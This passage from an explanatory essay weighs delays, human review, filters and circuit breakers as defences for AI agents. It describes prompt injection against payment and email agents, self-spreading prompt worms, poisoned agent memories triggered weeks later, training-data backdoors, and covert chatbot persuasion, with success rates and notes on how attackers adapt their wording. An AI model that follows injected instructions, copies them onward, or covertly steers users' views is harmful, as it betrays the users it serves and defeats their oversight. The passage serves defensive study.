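If f is 25 per cent and the reviewer is a clerk with separate records who misses one in five of the attacks that fooled the model, 5 per cent of attacks succeed. If the reviewer is instead a second copy of the model reading the same email, and it misses nine in ten, 22.5 per cent succeed. These values of m are only illustrations. The length of the hold isn't in the formula, and it matters only if the reviewer needs time to get the missing information. Checking an old invoice takes a minute, but reaching a supplier may take a day.

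The system already holds some information that can help a reviewer, such as the user's original request. If the user asked for a summary of the day's email, any payment is suspicious. The reviewer should also see which document the new account number came from. The payment system should display the payee and amount directly, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the attacker's story.

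Data leaks need a stricter check than payments do, because a bank can sometimes recover part of a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a file once a stranger has it. A reviewer has to see both the data and its destination before the agent sends anything. If the check fails, short-lived passwords limit the harm, but they don't help with a leaked medical record.

### When people approve everything

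Reviewers also get tired. An agent that asks permission before every action may ask dozens of times a day, and its user may start clicking "yes" without reading.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. A better test would include a few requests that users should refuse and compare how many of those users approve early and late in the day.

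Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be sensible for programming, where mistakes are usually reversible, but it is a poor way to supervise payments, because the money may have gone by the time the user interrupts.

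The most direct remedy is for the agent to ask for permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, running the agent in a sandbox, where it can't reach most files or websites, cut permission requests by 84 per cent. If a person has 30 minutes a day for approvals, going from 100 requests to 16 raises the time for each from 18 seconds to almost two minutes, which is enough to look up an old invoice.

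The hackers who used Claude Code let the agent work for hours instead of approving its thousands of requests one by one. They intervened at a few points: before it broke in, before it used stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and before it took data out. A company could put holds at equivalent points, such as before a payment to a new account, a grant of access or a transfer of files to outsiders.

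### Prompts that copy themselves

An injected instruction can tell an agent to pass the instruction on. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this in a laboratory. A malicious email entered the database of past messages that an email assistant consulted when drafting replies. The assistant then copied the instruction into its replies, which carried it to other people's assistants without anyone having to click on anything.

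Such a prompt spreads like a computer worm, but less reliably, which helps defenders. A computer with a particular flaw fails the same way every time, whereas an agent follows a malicious instruction only some of the time. If 5 per cent of the messages succeed, each infected agent has to send the prompt to more than 20 others before somebody cleans up the infection for the outbreak to grow.

As with worms, holding messages slows an outbreak but doesn't end it. If each infected agent infects two others and agents check their messages every five minutes, the twelfth round infects 4,096 agents an hour after the start. Holding every message for 30 minutes delays that round until seven hours after the start.

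If a filter blocks 60 per cent of the messages, each infected agent infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents, however fast they communicate. The filter doesn't need to be very good to do this, but attackers can reword the prompt until it gets through. Holding each message for half an hour then gives defenders seven hours instead of one to notice the new wording and block it. But holding every message that long would remove much of the reason for using agents, so a company might hold only those sent to an unusually large number of recipients.

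A malicious instruction can also multiply within a single agent. Yang and colleagues studied agents that saved notes about their work. An agent that had followed the instruction sometimes recorded this in a new note, which then looked like a precedent. In A-MEM, one of the five memory systems they tested, 63 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved the malicious text retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting only the original note by then would have left the copies in place.

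### Memories that wait for the right question

Many assistants save facts about their users, such as a preferred airline or the layout of a project. This allows attacks that can take effect much later than an ordinary injection. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies documents designed to make an assistant remember something false about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. Once the assistant saves the false memory, the attacker has nothing more to do. The memory stays inactive until the user asks for something related, perhaps weeks later.

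The researchers tested 700 pairings of a document with a false memory on six models. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of the false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64 per cent. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of those meant to make an agent take a harmful action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date.

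For these attacks to succeed, the system must save the memory and later retrieve it, and the model must act on it. When a separate program managed GPT-5.4's memories, it saved 61.5 per cent of those aimed at harmful actions. Related requests retrieved 98 per cent of the saved memories, and the model acted on 83 per cent of those retrieved, which gives an overall success rate of about 50 per cent. Across all six models, between 3 and 66 per cent of these attacks succeeded when the later request was related to the memory, but no more than 5 per cent when it was unrelated.

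The topic of the request triggers this attack. Holding every new memory for a week before the assistant may use it would achieve very little by itself, because the memory would be just as false and just as inconspicuous on the eighth day. But the user is the ideal reviewer here, because only they know whether they ever asked for their files to go to the address in the memory. The delay would help if the assistant saved the memory provisionally and asked the user, "Did you tell me this?", provided that it didn't ask about every memory it saved.

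Adding other memories weakens an agent's false memory more reliably than waiting does. Yang and colleagues followed agents for up to 60 sessions after a single malicious instruction. In four of the five memory systems, the instruction affected a smaller share of tasks in later sessions. In the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15 per cent of tasks after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta always keeps some memories in the agent's context.

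When the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and the highest rate in any system was 5.3 per cent. Later sessions add memories that compete with the false one, but a pause with no activity does not. Even a rate of 5.3 per cent can be too high, because in Memora, the system with that rate, the instruction still worked at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

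The researchers also used an AI model to reword the instruction so that it would work better in later sessions. The table compares how often the reworded version worked immediately with how often it worked later.

| Memory system | Runs in which it worked at once | Later tasks on which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 9% |
| Letta | 26% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 21% |
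| Memora | 25% | 30% |

In all five systems, attacks succeeded more often after the delay than before it. With the original wording, they had succeeded less often after the delay. An attacker who plans for a delay can therefore benefit from it, and a test that checks only an agent's immediate behavior would miss most of the danger.

Warnings in an assistant's standing instructions help until attackers adapt to them. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, one carefully tuned warning cut the share of false preferences saved by Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, from 95 to 6 per cent. When the researchers developed a new version of the attack with access to the warning, the share rose to 65 per cent. The same warning held up completely on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories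 more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks through memory. A company could limit the risk by letting its agent remember only what users type themselves, but the agent would then learn nothing from the documents they share.

### Poisoned training data

Attacks through training data can take even longer. Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can put up pages that teach a future model to misbehave when it reads a secret trigger phrase, then wait months for a company to collect the pages and train a model on them.

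*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous quantity for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

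With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a person who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding any that were poisoned.

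Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the number may not hold for them. Gibberish is also a mild form of sabotage. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage. But in that experiment they poisoned the much smaller set of examples used to adjust a finished model.

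A cooldown that limited a company to training on web pages at least six months old would hardly affect this attack, because the attacker would only have to publish six months earlier. People are unlikely to complain about 250 obscure pages in that time, since the pages harm nobody until a model has learned from them. Testing the finished model for longer doesn't help much either if the testers don't know the trigger.

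Filters do make the attack harder. If a filter removes 90 per cent of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish about 2,500 to get 250 through, and if it removes 99 per cent, about 25,000. That many similar pages would be easier to spot. Further training on clean text also helps somewhat. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German when it read a trigger, then continued training on clean data alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. As with false memories, the new material caused the change, and a model left untouched for the same time would have kept its backdoor.

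### Slow persuasion

Evidence so far suggests that gradual persuasion is harder than it sounds, though it looks like the ideal attack for an AI with plenty of time. A chatbot that talks to someone every day for months could change their mind too gradually for them or anyone else to notice.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

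Slower persuasion is evidently not always stronger, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject and then be discreet, while the open one could spend a whole conversation making its case. The covert chatbot's small effect may therefore be due to secrecy or a lack of opportunities. A chatbot that openly argued with a willing listener every day for eight weeks might do far better than either.

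The evidence about speed within a conversation is more direct. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, set AI systems against champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems won reliably, apparently because they could produce more information more quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it.

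This is a rare case in which slowing an AI down removed its advantage over people, at least in part. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the delay may have contributed little. An AI that only matches a coached expert is still very persuasive, and a limit on reply speed would not stop it from talking to a million people at once, which no expert can do.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI systems show in studies has not carried over to the real world. One reason may be that study participants have agreed to have the conversation, while most voters never open a chatbot to hear the case against their own opinions. This is less of a problem for fraudsters, because the victim of a romance scam wants to keep talking and may do so for months. None of these experiments tested that situation, so we shouldn't assume their reassuring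 results on politics apply to it. Delaying the final payment in such a scam would help only if a bank or a relative used the delay to step in.

### Speed limits for markets of agents

If agents buy and sell on people's behalf, they may race each other as trading firms do. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with some agents representing customers and others businesses. The customers' agents were so inclined to accept the first offer that responding quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. A dishonest seller in such a market would gain an advantage by responding faster than honest ones.

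The market could collect offers for a minute and then show them to the customer's agent all at once, in random order, a remedy suggested by the experience of stock exchanges. Sellers would gain nothing by being fast, though honest buyers would have to wait the extra minute. The Microsoft experiment measured the bias but did not test this remedy.

Other proposals concern crashes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests keeping agents' dealings inside controlled markets with audits, reputation systems and circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when something goes badly wrong. Two episodes in ordinary financial markets, where programs already do much of the trading, give some idea of how circuit breakers might perform.

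On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems paused trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds. The selling eased and the price began to recover. Five seconds was long enough for buyers to return because most of them were also watching through computers. But the pause covered only that contract, and many individual shares kept falling elsewhere, a few to one cent. This was a single event with nothing to compare it to, so the price might have recovered without the pause.

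China's experience was worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in a main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. The rule closed the market early on its first day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the rule after four days.

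Pausing a system of AI agents can give other participants time to return if the pause is short and unpredictable. A long halt at a known threshold instead gives every agent a reason to act before the others, and agents that run on the same model might all decide to do so at the same moment.

A speed limit for agents would also have to define what counts as one agent. If each may make ten purchases an hour, someone who wants to make 1,000 can start 100 agents at almost no cost. The limit therefore has to apply to the person or company behind the agents, so the market has to check identities. Circuit breakers, by contrast, let one participant halt everybody. A seller losing to a rival could trigger one with a few cheap agents, so the market would need to charge for false trades or halt only the accounts involved.
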